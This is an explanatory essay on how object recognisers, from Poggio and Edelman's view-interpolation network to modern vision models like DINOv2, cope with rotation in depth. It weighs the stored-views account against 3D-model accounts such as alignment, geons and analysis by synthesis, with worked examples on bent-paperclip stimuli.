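# Do neural networks build 3D models of objects or combine memorized views?

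## What it means to hold a 3D model of an object

Object recognition is the task of identifying an object from an image of it. Much of the difficulty is that the same object can look very different from different angles, as a chair does from the front and from above. People handle this well for familiar objects, and so do many artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of numerical weights. Psychologists and computer scientists have disagreed for decades about how such recognition works. A recogniser might hold the object's three-dimensional shape and use it to work out how the object would look from any angle. It might instead hold remembered views and search for the nearest match, or do something in between, such as blending those views.

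The usual test object in this dispute is a bent paperclip, a length of wire with a few random bends. A system is shown photographs of one clip from several angles, then has to pick out a photograph of it from a new angle among photographs of other clips. The question is what the system must have stored to do this. In *Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel (2023) generated 10,000 such clips by computer and trained networks to tell them apart from a limited number of views, a view being the two-dimensional image of an object from one camera position. Each clip has eight vertices (its bends and its two ends), each with three coordinates, so 24 numbers describe the clip completely, apart from the thickness of the wire. A view gives only two coordinates per vertex, or 16 numbers. The missing eight are the depths, the distances of the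 vertices from the camera, and a system with a 3D model of the clip must have recovered them somehow.

### How a view comes about

A camera projects each point of an object onto a flat image along a straight line through the camera's centre. Where the points land depends on the object's pose relative to the camera, which takes six numbers to specify: three for position (left or right, up or down, near or far) and three for rotation (pitch, yaw and roll).

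Four of the six movements are easy to handle. Moving the clip sideways or up and down shifts its image, moving it further away shrinks the image, and rolling it about the line of sight rotates the image. In each case a program can compute the new image from the old one without any information about the clip. This is only an approximation, because an object close to the lens shows a slightly different side as it moves across the frame, but it works well for distant objects. Engineers usually handle these changes with data augmentation, which means training the network on shifted, rescaled and rotated copies of each image until it learns to give the same output for all of them.

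Pitch and yaw remain. Together they amount to the direction from which the camera looks, so one can picture the remaining views as points on a sphere around the object. A change in either is a rotation in depth. Suppose the clip turns by an angle $\theta$ about its vertical axis. A vertex at horizontal position $x$, height $y$ and depth $z$ then appears at

$$x' = x\cos\theta + z\sin\theta, \qquad y' = y.$$

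The new position depends on $z$, which the old image does not record. Suppose two bends sit one above the other in the first photograph, both at $x = 1$ cm, with depths of 0 and 1 cm. After a 30-degree turn in depth, they appear at about 0.87 and 1.37 cm, a half-centimetre gap that can't be predicted from their positions in the first photograph. The formula for a turn within the image plane contains only $x$ and $y$. Biederman and Bar (1999) make the same distinction in *One-shot viewpoint invariance in matching novel objects*. They say that standard algorithms readily compensate for changes of position, size and orientation in the plane, but lose the ability to tell objects apart when the rotation is in depth.

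Most objects also hide parts of themselves, which is called self-occlusion. When a mug is turned far enough, its handle disappears behind the body, and no formula can recover a surface that has never been in sight. If a recogniser has seen only the front of a chair and fails on the back, the failure is weak evidence about whether it builds 3D models, because a system that did build them would also have had no information about the back. This is the main reason for using paperclips. A thin wire hides almost none of itself, so nearly all of the change between its views comes from projection, and failures cannot be blamed on unseen surfaces. Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio (1994), in *Viewer-Centered Object Recognition in Monkeys*, make this point about their own wire stimuli, which are entirely visible from any angle.

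### Invariance and equivariance

Two terms describe how a network's internal numbers respond when an image changes. Write $\phi(\mathbf{x})$ for the numbers (the code, or representation) that the network computes from an image $\mathbf{x}$, and $g$ for a change to the image, such as a shift. By the definition of Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, the code is equivariant to $g$ when a single map $M_g$ satisfies

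$$\phi(g\mathbf{x}) \approx M_g\,\phi(\mathbf{x})$$

for every image. Invariance is the special case where $M_g$ does nothing and the code comes out the same before and after. Lenc and Vedaldi add that $M_g$ should be simple, for example linear, because otherwise the definition demands very little: any code that loses no information about the image, raw pixels included, has some $M_g$.

Applied to viewpoint, invariance means that the response stays the same as the camera moves around the object, and equivariance means that it changes in a predictable way. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, scored both properties layer by layer in an image classifier, using small shifts, rescalings and rotations within the image plane. Invariance rose with depth, from about 0.11 in the early layers to 0.34 in the last, while equivariance started near 0.95 and declined. But training on transformed copies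 of the images raised both scores in the deeper layers, so the two properties are less opposed than they sound.

Rotation in depth fits the definition awkwardly, because no fixed rule turns one image into the next. Suppose a second clip is the same as the earlier one but with every depth reversed, so that a bend 1 cm behind the middle now sits 1 cm in front. As bare line drawings, with no shading, overlap or perspective, the two clips look identical from the front. After both turn by 30 degrees, the bend that appeared at 1.37 cm on one appears at 0.37 cm on the other. The same rotation can therefore turn one starting image into two different images, so no code computed from bare drawings can be equivariant to rotation in depth across all clips. The depths have to come from shading, a second view, or experience of similar shapes. This makes viewpoint equivariance more interesting to find in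 a network than equivariance to shifts, although a network could also show it for objects whose views it has memorised.

### Why mirror images are a hard case

The depth-reversed clip is also the mirror image of the original, and like a left and a right glove, the two cannot be rotated to match. In the mental rotation task, a person sees two pictures and judges whether they show one shape rotated or a shape and its mirror image. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, argue that a completely rotation-invariant code is unsuited to this task because it discards the orientation information that distinguishes a rotated object from a mirrored one.

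The codes that vision networks tend to learn do lose handedness, but a code can be invariant to rotation and still keep it, provided that it is not also invariant to reflection. Reflection preserves every distance and every angle, so a network that receives only the distances between pairs of atoms cannot distinguish a molecule from its mirror image. *Field-based Molecule Generation* (Dumitrescu, Korpela and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem for drugs, where the two forms can have very different effects. Similarly, a wire made of three 1 cm segments, each at right angles to the other two, has the same lengths, angles and distances between vertices as its mirror image. A signed quantity can distinguish the two wires. If $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are the three segments as vectors, the product $(\mathbf{a}\times\mathbf{b})\cdot\mathbf{c}$ equals $+1$ for one wire and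 $-1$ for the other, and no rotation changes the sign. *Learning Molecular Chirality via Chiral Determinant Kernels* (2026) builds on a quantity of this kind for molecules.

The signed product, however, needs all three coordinates of every segment. A network that starts from an image therefore has to combine left and right, up and down, and near and far, all relative to the camera, before it can work out the object's handedness. If it discards the pose before then, it can no longer tell the object from its mirror image. Ordinary training pushes it to discard the pose early, because tracking which way a chair faces doesn't help a network learn to answer "chair" for every picture of a chair. A very common augmentation also flips images left to right, which turns a photograph of a clip into a photograph of the mirror-image clip. Siddiqui and colleagues used such flips, as did the developers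 of several of the models that Mason and colleagues tested, so those networks were in effect trained to ignore handedness.

### Object-centred and viewer-centred description

Any description of a shape needs a frame of reference. A viewer-centred description of a bent clip measures from the camera, recording, for example, that one bend is to the right of another and a little nearer. These measurements all change when the clip turns. An object-centred description measures from axes fixed in the clip, perhaps along its longest dimension, so its measurements stay the same. Marr and Nishihara (1977), in *Representation and Recognition of the Spatial Organization of Three Dimensional Shapes*, set out what a system must do to get from the first description to the second. It must find the shape's natural axes in the image, then convert their viewer-centred specification into object-centred coordinates.

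Tarr and Pinker (1990) point out in *When Does Human Object Recognition Use a Viewer-Centered Reference Frame?* that a system might attach axes to an object without labelling the frame as right-handed or left-handed. It would then give a shape and its mirror image the same description.

A viewer-centred representation can include depth. Logothetis and colleagues use "viewer-centred" for a set of two-dimensional views, which is what the term most often means in this debate. But a depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to each visible point, is also viewer-centred. The test of a 3D model is whether the system could derive any view of the object from what it holds. A complete shape described in camera coordinates would pass because the system can rotate it, but a depth map of the front of a chair would fail because it lacks the far side.

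### The networks, and how researchers look inside them

The dispute now concerns several kinds of network. Single-image models learn from large collections of unrelated photographs. DINOv2, from Meta, trained on 142 million unlabeled images, learning to produce matching outputs for different crops and distortions of the same picture. CLIP learned to match images with their captions. Neither procedure pairs photographs of one object taken from different camera positions. Multi-view models, such as VGGT, receive several images of one scene and learn to predict depth and camera position. Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text.

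All of these networks compute in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training changes the network's weights. Afterwards, a researcher can hold the weights fixed, feed in images and record the numbers at any layer, which are called frozen features. A probe is a small model trained on frozen features to test what information they contain. For example, Mason and colleagues rendered 20,000 pairs of pictures for each version of their mental rotation task, took the output of every layer for both pictures, and trained a small classifier to predict whether the second showed the same object rotated or a mirrored one. If the classifier succeeds on pairs it was not trained on, the features contain enough information to tell the two cases apart. But the network may not use that information, and a probe with enough capacity may be computing some of the geometry itself.

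### Why accuracy at new angles does not settle the matter

High accuracy on familiar objects shown from new angles doesn't reveal whether a network builds 3D models or combines stored views. Logothetis and colleagues write that a recogniser based on 3D descriptions "can not easily be discerned" from one that has stored enough views, and the number needed may be small. Suppose a stored view works for any camera direction within 30 degrees of it, roughly the range over which their monkeys could generalise. One view then covers $(1-\cos 30^\circ)/2$ of the viewing sphere, or about 6.7%. Covering the whole sphere takes at least 15 views, and a couple of dozen would leave no gaps. A network trained on hundreds of millions of photographs has very likely encountered common kinds of chair from all of those directions.

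Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr (1994), in *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?*, warn that people may recognise a new object equally well from every angle because it has a local feature that the other objects in the experiment lack. If only one clip in the set has a sharp hook, people can recognise it without a 3D model or a good memory for views. They also warn that performance might vary with viewpoint even if a system can form viewpoint-invariant representations, either because it has not yet had enough experience to form one or because the task requires judging handedness when recognition alone would not.

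Distinguishing the two accounts requires tests on which they predict errors on different views. The experimenter has to know exactly which views the system has seen, keep them few, and confine them to part of the viewing sphere. The objects should have similar parts in different arrangements, so that no single feature identifies an object. Siddiqui and colleagues trained on clips of objects turning about the vertical axis only and tested on all three axes, because a system with a full 3D model should cope with any axis after a couple of views, whereas one that matches against stored views should fail as soon as the object has turned far from the nearest stored view, whatever the axis.

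## The stored-views account of recognition

The stored-views account holds that a system recognises an object by comparing the image with remembered views. It appealed to researchers partly because work on the alternative had stalled. Marr and Nishihara's theory required the visual system to reconstruct an object's shape before looking it up in memory. Bülthoff and colleagues write that nobody ever implemented the theory, because recovering shape from arbitrary images proved too difficult.

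Simple template matching looked no better, because an object has infinitely many views and a template that matches only its own view fails a few degrees away. In 1990 Tomaso Poggio and Shimon Edelman published a small network that avoided both problems. It stores a modest number of views of an object and learns a smooth function that fills in the views between them. Their original function turned any view of the object into a standard view. Later papers mostly describe a simpler version that outputs a single score for how well the image matches the object.

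### How the network computes a score

The network first turns the image into a list of numbers, $\mathbf{x}$. For a bent paperclip these can be the 16 image coordinates of its eight vertices. The network has one unit for each stored view $\mathbf{t}_i$, which is a list of the same length. The unit measures the distance between the two lists (the square root of the summed squared differences) and passes it through a bell-shaped curve, which equals 1 when the image matches the stored view exactly and falls towards 0 as they diverge. A function of this kind, which depends only on the distance from a centre, is a radial basis function. The network then multiplies each unit's response by a weight $c_i$, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold $\tau$:

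$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{t}_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \text{recognise the object if } f(\mathbf{x}) > \tau.$$

Poggio and Hurlbert (1993), in *Observations on Cortical Mechanisms for Object Recognition and Learning*, describe each unit as performing "blurred" template matching. The width $\sigma$ sets the amount of blur. If $\sigma$ is very small, the network becomes a look-up table that responds only to exact matches, and if $\sigma$ is very large, it starts to accept other clips.

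The weights come from training. In *View-based Models of 3D Object Recognition and Class-specific Invariances*, Logothetis, Vetter and colleagues (1994) gave a network four views of one clip, along with views of similar clips as negative examples, and chose the weights that produced the fewest misclassifications. Each of the four units responded mainly to views near its own, but their weighted sum was almost the same for every view of the clip and distinguished it from 300 others.

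This procedure doesn't compute depth, but depth affects the result by changing the distances between images. In the earlier example, two bends both lie at $x = 1$ cm, with depths of 0 and 1 cm. A 30-degree turn shifts them by −0.13 and +0.37 cm, so the new view lies 0.39 cm from the stored one, counting only these two points. If both bends had a depth of 0, each would shift by −0.13 cm and the distance would be 0.19 cm. A flat clip therefore stays close to its stored view over a larger turn than a deep one does, and the range of angles that a stored view covers varies between objects and between directions of turn.

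### An example with three stored views

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the response depends only on the angle between the new view and the stored one, with a width of 40 degrees, and that all weights equal 1. The network stores views of a clip at 0, 120 and 240 degrees around the vertical axis. A new view at 60 degrees is 60 degrees away from two of them, and each gives

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{60^2}{2\times 40^2}\right) \approx 0.32.$$

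The third stored view is 180 degrees away and adds almost nothing, so the total is 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5, the network recognises the clip. A network that had stored only the view at 0 degrees would score 0.32 and not recognise it. The total is lowest halfway between stored views, so three views are enough for the whole circle. If the network applied the same threshold to each view separately, each would cover only 47 degrees to either side, which would leave gaps.

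A system that uses only the nearest stored view could also cover the circle if its threshold were 0.3. But it would then accept any other clip that happened to resemble one stored view to that degree. The summing network rejects such a clip unless it also resembles a second stored view, and a clip is less likely to resemble two views by chance than one. So adding up the responses reduces false matches compared with nearest-view lookup, without any 3D model.

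Siddiqui and colleagues tested deep networks against pure view matching, which they define as choosing the nearest training view. To predict how such a system would perform, they measured how accuracy fell as the object rotated away from a single training view and placed a copy of that curve at every training angle. Their networks beat this prediction at angles between the training views, which counts against nearest-view lookup. But a network that combines stored views, like Poggio and Edelman's, would beat it too, so the result doesn't rule out that kind of model.

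### Predictions about errors

Suppose the network loses its view at 240 degrees and keeps those at 0 and 120. A new view at 60 degrees still scores 0.65. A new view at 300 degrees is also 60 degrees from the nearest stored view, but it has no stored view nearby on its other side, so the network scores it 0.32 and rejects it. The account therefore predicts good interpolation between stored views and poor extrapolation beyond them. It also predicts poor recognition when the object turns about a different axis, because the resulting image can be far from every stored view. With only one stored view, errors should increase with angle in every direction.

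Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr proposed that people use stored views to tell similar objects apart. On their theory, people remember an object as a set of linked views, each essentially a flat image with limited depth information. An image activates each stored view in proportion to its similarity, and the person recognises the object if the set as a whole becomes active enough. They report that the interpolation model best fitted people's errors on wire objects.

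Errors receive particular attention because response times are harder to interpret. Someone mentally rotating a 3D model might take longer for a larger turn, so slow answers at unfamiliar angles fit either account. But once the rotation is complete, the answer should be right. If errors keep rising with distance from the familiar views, even when people have had good depth information, that is harder to explain with a 3D model.

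Tarr (1995), in *Rotating objects to recognize them*, defends a related version, in which people mentally transform the image until it matches the nearest familiar view. Recognition can then become slower and less accurate the further the image is from that view. This version also explains why people easily recognise familiar objects from almost any angle, because they have stored views from all around the object and add more with practice. Practice at a few angles should then help only near those angles, and Bülthoff and colleagues cite experiments in which it did.

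The claim applies only to identifying one particular object among similar ones, such as one model of car among others. A system can tell a chair from a dog using features that look much the same from every side, and Logothetis, Vetter and their co-authors allow that a single unit tuned to such features might be enough.

### The memory objection

The standard objection is that the account needs too much memory. A system that needed one view for every square degree of the viewing sphere would store about 41,000 views of each object, before allowing for changes in lighting. Logothetis and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers found the account implausible for this reason, but they reply that interpolation makes most of those views unnecessary. Poggio and Edelman's network needed 80 to 100 views to cover the whole sphere for one clip, and the monkeys in the memo by Logothetis and colleagues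 needed only about 10. That is below the earlier minimum of 15 for views that work alone, so the monkeys seem to have benefited from combining views.

This reply seems good enough to show that storing views is feasible. For clips with eight vertices, 100 views take 1,600 numbers per clip, or 16 million for 10,000 clips, which a modern computer can easily store. A 3D model of the same clip needs only 24 numbers, so storing views still takes more than 60 times as much space.

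The cost in experience is more of a problem. A system can't store 100 views of an object that it has seen once, yet people can often recognise a face from a new angle after a single look. Vetter, Poggio and Bülthoff (1992), in *3D Object Recognition*, answer that a system can make some of the missing views itself if it knows that the object is symmetric. Suppose two matching points, such as the outer corners of the eyes, lie at horizontal positions $a$ and $-a$ and share a depth $z$. After a turn of $\theta$ they appear at

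$$x_1 = a\cos\theta + z\sin\theta, \qquad x_2 = -a\cos\theta + z\sin\theta.$$

After a turn of $-\theta$ the two points would appear at $-x_2$ and $-x_1$. So if the system swaps the two positions and reverses their signs, it gets a correct view from the other side without knowing $a$, $z$ or $\theta$. A view at 30 degrees gives one at −30 degrees, but an exactly frontal view gives no new view. Vetter and colleagues call the generated views "virtual" views, and they found that people generalised better from a single view when the wire object was symmetric (77% correct) than when it was asymmetric (64%).

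Other objects need other kinds of prior knowledge. Logothetis, Vetter and their co-authors suggest using example faces to learn how faces generally change as they turn, then applying that change to a single picture of a new face. Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar (1997) similarly estimate a new object's views by interpolating between the views of familiar reference shapes. These proposals reduce the number of views needed per object, but they work only for objects that resemble something the system already knows. A randomly bent paperclip has no symmetry and only loosely resembles other clips.

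### Can stored views match a 3D model?

Breuel (2003) argues in *View Based Methods can achieve Bayes-Optimal 3D Recognition* that, in principle, a system that relies on stored views can recognize objects as accurately as one that builds 3D models. He compares two systems trained on the same views. The first receives only the distances between the new view and each stored view, plus the distances among the stored views. The second receives all the coordinates and builds the best 3D models it can from the training views.

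His proof that it need not do so treats a view of $k$ points as a single point in a space of $2k$ dimensions. Distances to enough known points fix a position, just as distances to several radio masts fix a ship's position. With at least $2k$ stored views across all objects (16 for the clips), the system can almost always recover the coordinates of every view. The recovered views may be shifted, rotated or mirrored as a group, but this makes no difference if the decision rule ignores such changes. The system can then apply the best available 3D procedure to them. Keeping only the distances therefore loses no information, and Breuel also shows that the restricted system needs no more training views than its rival.

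However, the proof lets the system combine the distances in any way, including by rebuilding the views and fitting a 3D model to them. Poggio and Edelman's weighted sum is a much simpler combination. Breuel thinks it plausible that sums of this form over millions of stored views would come close to the best possible performance, but he doesn't prove this.

The example network with views at 0 and 120 degrees shows the difference. If $x$ and $x'$ are a vertex's positions in the two views and $\theta$ is the known turn between them, its depth is

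$$z = \frac{x' - x\cos\theta}{\sin\theta}.$$

The two stored views therefore contain enough information to predict the view at 300 degrees, but the network rejects that view because it never calculates the depths. Poggio and Hurlbert considered it irrelevant whether representations are 2D or 3D, and preferred to ask what information neurons make explicit. The distinction still matters for predicting errors, since a system that calculated the depths would recognize the view at 300 degrees.

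### Networks that have seen most angles

Modern image networks do not keep a list of views, so the stored-views account has to be restated to apply to them. In the modern version, the weights act as the memory, and training on vast collections of photographs has filled it with most angles of common objects. If so, networks appear viewpoint-invariant because they interpolate between many closely spaced views. The objection that the account requires too much memory has little force against this version, because training sets now contain far more views than anyone in 1990 would have proposed to store.

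"Most angles" is probably too strong, however, because people tend to photograph objects from roughly the object's own level. *Every9D-22M* (2026), which introduces a large dataset of everyday objects with labelled poses, reports that viewpoints in the older ImageNet3D dataset concentrate sharply along the equator of the viewing sphere. A band reaching 15 degrees above and below the equator covers only about a quarter of the sphere. On the new dataset, the best earlier model estimated an object's orientation to within 30 degrees at most 47.4% of the time. This is only indirect evidence, since estimating orientation is a different task from recognition, but if the modern claim is right, networks should have trouble recognizing objects from angles that photographers avoid.

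A stored-views system can also be built from a modern network's features. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) cut pictures of objects into small patches, computed each patch's features with a frozen network, and stored the features with labels such as "sofa" or "background". For a picture from a new angle, they labelled each patch by a weighted vote among the 30 most similar stored patches. They scored the result by overlap, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area.

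With stored views at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, features from DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2) scored 0.809 at the angles in between. With only the 0-degree views stored, they averaged 0.773 on angles from 15 to 90 degrees. The same change reduced the score of features from another network, TIPS, from 0.667 to 0.462. Both networks were tested with the same memory and matching rule, so the difference comes from the features.

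All the networks lost accuracy as the angle grew, as the stored-views account predicts, but most of the loss came with the first small turns. The bell curve in the three-view example, by contrast, is flat near the stored view and steepest 40 degrees away. The task was also much easier than telling paperclips apart, because the 15 categories included stoves, toy dragons and broccoli, which differ in colour and texture as well as shape. DINOv3's small loss over 90 degrees could therefore mean that its features capture something about shape, or only that an object's colour and texture look similar from every side.

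## The 3D-model account of recognition

A system that holds a 3D model needs to store an object's shape only once, because it can compute any view from that shape. Such a system would recognise the clip at 300 degrees, which the network of stored views rejected. The account has three main versions. Alignment fits a stored shape to the image, structural description lists an object's parts and how they connect, and analysis by synthesis searches for a shape that would produce the image.

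### Alignment

*An Approach to Object Recognition* (Ullman, 1986) treats recognition as a search for the stored object and pose that best fit an image. Trying every combination would be very slow. Camera directions about 10 degrees apart and rolls in steps of 10 degrees give roughly 15,000 poses, so a system that knew 10,000 clips would make about 150 million comparisons per image. Ullman proposed calculating the pose first, from a handful of points. The system then compares each object with the image only once, in the only pose that could be right.

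The system first finds distinctive points in the image, such as deep notches, sharp bends and the centres of small closed shapes. It labels each point by type and uses the labels to pair three of the points with points on a stored model. Then it solves for the object's pose, which has six unknowns: three for rotation, two for position in the image and one for size, which stands in for distance. Each pair of points gives two equations, so three pairs give six. Ullman notes that having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a single solution, and he adds a proof.

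To see how the solution works, place the first point at the origin in both the model and the image, and rotate each so that the second point lies on the horizontal axis. The model points are then $(0,0)$, $(a,0)$ and $(b,c)$, all at depth 0, and the image points are $(0,0)$, $(p,0)$ and $(q,r)$. If the object tilts by $\theta$ about the horizontal axis, turns by $\phi$ about the vertical axis and changes size by a factor $s$, then

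$$s\,a\cos\phi = p, \qquad s\,c\cos\theta = r, \qquad s\,(b\cos\phi + c\sin\theta\sin\phi) = q.$$

The first two equations give the cosines in terms of $s$, and substituting them into the third gives a quadratic in $s^2$. Suppose the model points are $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(1,2)$ and the image points are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$. The quadratic has two solutions, $s^2 = 1$ and $s^2 = 1/16$, but the second is impossible because it would require $\cos\phi = 2$. So $s = 1$, both cosines are one half, and the object has tilted and turned by 60 degrees each.

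One ambiguity remains, because setting both angles to −60 degrees fits the three points equally well. This doesn't matter for a flat object, which looks the same in both poses, but it does for a solid one. A fourth point 1 cm behind the first would appear at (0.43, −0.87) in one pose and at (−0.43, 0.87) in the other, so the system can tell which pose is right by checking where that point appears.

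Finally, the system applies the pose to the rest of the model to predict the object's image, and compares the prediction with the actual image. Only this step provides evidence for or against a model, because some pose will always bring three model points onto three image points, provided they don't lie on a line. A wrong clip can therefore fit at three vertices, but its other five will usually land in the wrong places.

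The weak point of the 3D-model account is pairing the stored model's vertices with those in the image. There are 336 ways to pair three chosen vertices of a stored clip with the eight in an image, and each gives a different pose. Following the wire from end to end reduces these to two, but the vertices of most objects have no such order, which is why the labels are needed.

Daniel Huttenlocher wrote a program that used this method to recognise flat machine parts turned in depth, each of which needs only one frontal picture as its model. For solid objects, Ullman described two options. The system could keep a single 3D model and work out which surfaces are hidden in each pose, or it could keep several models from different viewing positions and use alignment to compensate for the remaining differences in viewpoint. The second option is close to the stored-views account, so evidence that people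 or networks align images would not show that they hold complete 3D models.

### Parts and their relations

Marr and Nishihara argued that a shape description useful for recognition should be computable from an image, always be the same for the same shape, and stay stable under small variations while still recording fine differences. They proposed describing shapes as parts at several scales. One long stick can stand for a whole arm, and shorter sticks for the hand and fingers, so a system can first recognise a human figure and then look at the details. They illustrated this with pipe-cleaner animals, which people can identify from the arrangement and relative lengths of a few sticks. They also accepted that simpler methods sometimes suffice. For example, a squirrel that only needs to tell trees from other things could rely on how a vertical trunk looks from the ground.

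Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, kept the parts but dropped most of the measurements. In his theory, people divide an object where its outline turns sharply inwards and match each piece to one of 36 simple volumes called geons, such as a block, a cylinder or a cone. The 36 geons are the combinations of four properties: whether the cross-section's edges are straight or curved (2 options), whether the cross-section has full symmetry, mirror symmetry only or neither (3), whether it stays the same size, expands, or expands and then contracts along the geon's length (3), and whether the geon's axis is straight or curved (2). The description also records how the geons connect, which distinguishes a cup, with a curved handle on the side of a cylinder, from a pail, with the same handle across the top.

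Biederman chose these properties because a viewer can detect them from the edges in a flat image, from almost any angle. The five properties are whether an edge is straight, whether it is curved, whether a shape is symmetrical, whether edges run parallel and whether they end at a common point. A straight edge looks straight from everywhere, and a curved edge looks straight only if the camera lies in the plane of the curve. Lengths and angles in the image change as the object turns. Biederman calls the stable properties non-accidental, since a coincidence of viewpoint would rarely produce them in an image. He also argues that fast recognition can't depend on fine measurement, because people name objects in a fraction of a second but are slow and inaccurate at judging whether a line is 10, 12 or 14 cm long.

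The theory predicts that recognition is independent of viewpoint only under three conditions, which Biederman and Peter Gerhardstein set out in 1993. The object must break down into geons, its description must differ from those of the objects it could be confused with, and both views must show the same geons in the same relations. *Testing conditions for viewpoint invariance in object recognition* (Hayward and Tarr, 1997) reports that viewpoint still affected people's performance when all three conditions held.

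A geon description is not a 3D model in the strict sense, because it can't produce every view of an object. "A cylinder on top of a wedge" leaves out the cylinder's height and the wedge's slope, so no system could draw the object accurately from it. Biederman left open whether the brain constructs volumes at all, since edges in the flat image are enough to identify each geon. Later, in *Recognizing Depth-Rotated Objects* (2001), he said that widely different views of an object need different descriptions, and that he should probably count as the originator of view-based theories. The remark is partly a joke, but fair, because a set of geon descriptions for different sides of an object is a set of stored views in a more abstract format.

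### Analysis by synthesis

A graphics program produces an image from a shape, a pose and lighting. Analysis by synthesis, also called inverse graphics, tries to run this process backwards. The system guesses a shape and pose, renders the image they would produce, compares it with the real one, and adjusts the guess until the two agree. David Lowe's SCERPO program of the mid-1980s worked partly in this way. As Ullman describes it, SCERPO had no separate alignment stage and instead refined its estimate of the pose step by step while matching the object. SCERPO already had the shapes of its objects, while the more ambitious version of analysis by synthesis infers the shape as well.

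Many shapes can produce the same image, so the system also needs to know which shapes are likely. The usual way to write this is with Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{shape}, \text{pose} \mid \text{image}) \;\propto\; p(\text{image} \mid \text{shape}, \text{pose}) \; p(\text{shape}) \; p(\text{pose}).$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the rendered image fits. The other two are prior probabilities, which don't depend on the image. Suppose a line in an image looks straight, and that a curved edge looks straight only when the camera is within 2 degrees of the plane in which the edge curves. About 3.5% of camera directions are that close. If straight and curved edges are equally common and all camera directions are equally likely, the odds are about 29 to 1 that the edge is really straight. So Biederman's rule that straight lines in images come from straight edges follows from the general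 method and doesn't need to be a separate assumption.

The method can also use shading, shadows and overlap as well as edges, because all of these affect the rendered image. It can estimate hidden surfaces too, since the expectations about shape cover the back of a chair as well as the front. In this respect it comes closest to a complete 3D model. But where the image carries no information, the answer is only as good as the expectations. A line drawing of a paperclip fits the clip and its depth-reversed version equally well, and knowing what wires are typically like wouldn't help to choose between them.

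The search is also slow, and it can settle on a wrong shape that no small adjustment improves. A common remedy is to train a network to make the first guess, then use rendering to check and refine it. If the guess becomes good enough, the system can skip rendering. It's then hard to tell whether the network is still doing analysis by synthesis or has learned to map images directly to shapes.

### Accuracy and response time as the angle grows

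Like mental rotation, alignment might take longer for larger rotations, but it shouldn't make more errors as long as the distinctive points remain visible. Whether it takes longer depends on how the system finds the pose. Solving the equations above takes the same number of steps for any angle, while a system that rotated its model a little at a time would need more steps for a larger rotation. Bülthoff and colleagues consider both constant and increasing response times consistent with alignment. People take longer for larger rotations when they deliberately compare two views of an unfamiliar shape, but Ullman thought it unclear whether that slow process plays any part in ordinary recognition.

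Geon theory predicts that recognition is equally fast and accurate from every angle that shows the same parts, and abruptly worse when a part disappears. A cup should be equally easy to recognise from every angle that shows its handle, and harder as soon as the handle passes behind the body. A 10-degree turn that hides the handle should therefore impair recognition more than a 60-degree turn that keeps it in view. A gradual rise in errors with angle, with all the parts in view, would count against the theory.

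The geon account and the model-rotation account also make different predictions about turns of 180 degrees. From directly behind, a bent paperclip looks roughly like the mirror image of its front view, whatever the depths of its parts. Reflection keeps straight edges straight and parallel edges parallel, so the geon account predicts that the turn will have little effect on recognition. A system that rotated a 3D model in small steps would take longest on this turn. Biederman reports that 180-degree turns have little effect, but a system that stored views and tolerated mirror images would give the same result.

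The predictions of analysis by synthesis depend on where the search starts. A search that begins from a familiar pose and adjusts it would take longer for larger turns and would sometimes get stuck, so errors would rise too. A system trained to make a good first guess would lose little speed or accuracy at angles like those in its training, but might lose a lot at other angles. Because its predictions vary in this way, this version of the account is the hardest to refute with behavioural data.

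### Built-in knowledge or learning from experience

The debate over innate knowledge concerns general facts about objects, not the shapes of particular things such as bicycles. These facts include that objects have backs, that most keep their shape when they move, and that their images change in certain ways as they turn. Ullman's three-point equations, for example, assume a rigid object. A programmer can build that assumption into a system, and evolution may have built a similar one into the brain. Alternatively, a general-purpose learner might discover these regularities by watching things move.

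Biederman leans towards the first position for parts. He argues that people describe an unfamiliar object by its parts the first time they see it, before they could know which features distinguish it from other objects. He thinks this ability is probably well developed by late infancy. He contrasts it with the monkey neurons that respond to particular trained objects, which develop only after at least tens of thousands of training trials.

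Biederman's 1987 paper also cites a study in which people from rural Botswana, who had seen fewer rectangular buildings than Westerners, showed a stronger tendency to interpret certain drawn corners as right angles. This counts against the idea that people learn the tendency from living among such buildings. It doesn't rule out learning in general, since children everywhere see objects turn in their hands, and by late infancy they have had many months of this.

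Objects turn smoothly, so successive images on the retina usually show the same object from slightly different angles. This gives a learner pairs of views without labels. A learner that tried to predict the next image would do better if it worked out depth, because how far each point moves depends on its depth. It would also find that some properties hardly change during a turn, including the straight, curved and parallel edges on which geons depend. So even if people use geons, they may have learned to. Multi-view models such as VGGT also learn geometry from several images of a scene, but their developers supply the correct depths and camera positions during training.

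Geometry that a programmer has built in applies to rotation about every axis from the start, while learned geometry may cover only the rotations the learner has experienced. A network trained on objects turning about the vertical axis could therefore fail when they tip forwards. Success on the new axis wouldn't settle whether the geometry was built in or learned, because a network might have learned the general rule. Failure would show that this network, with this training, had not learned it.

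### Photographs and fine detail

The most common practical objection to geons is that programs can't reliably extract parts from photographs. Shadows, printed patterns and reflections produce edges unrelated to an object's shape. JIM, a computer implementation of the theory by John Hummel and Biederman, avoided the problem by taking simplified line drawings as input. Biederman blames the edge-finding programs of the time. He argues that the task must be possible because people pick out the important edges of unfamiliar objects without effort. He also cites a 1996 program by Zerroug and Nevatia that recovered part volumes from a single greyscale image.

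This answers only half of the objection. It shows that a visual system can find the right edges, but the system could just as well compare those edges with stored views. Some objects are also hard to divide into parts no matter how clean the edges are. Ullman's examples are a shoe, a loaf of bread and a rabbit.

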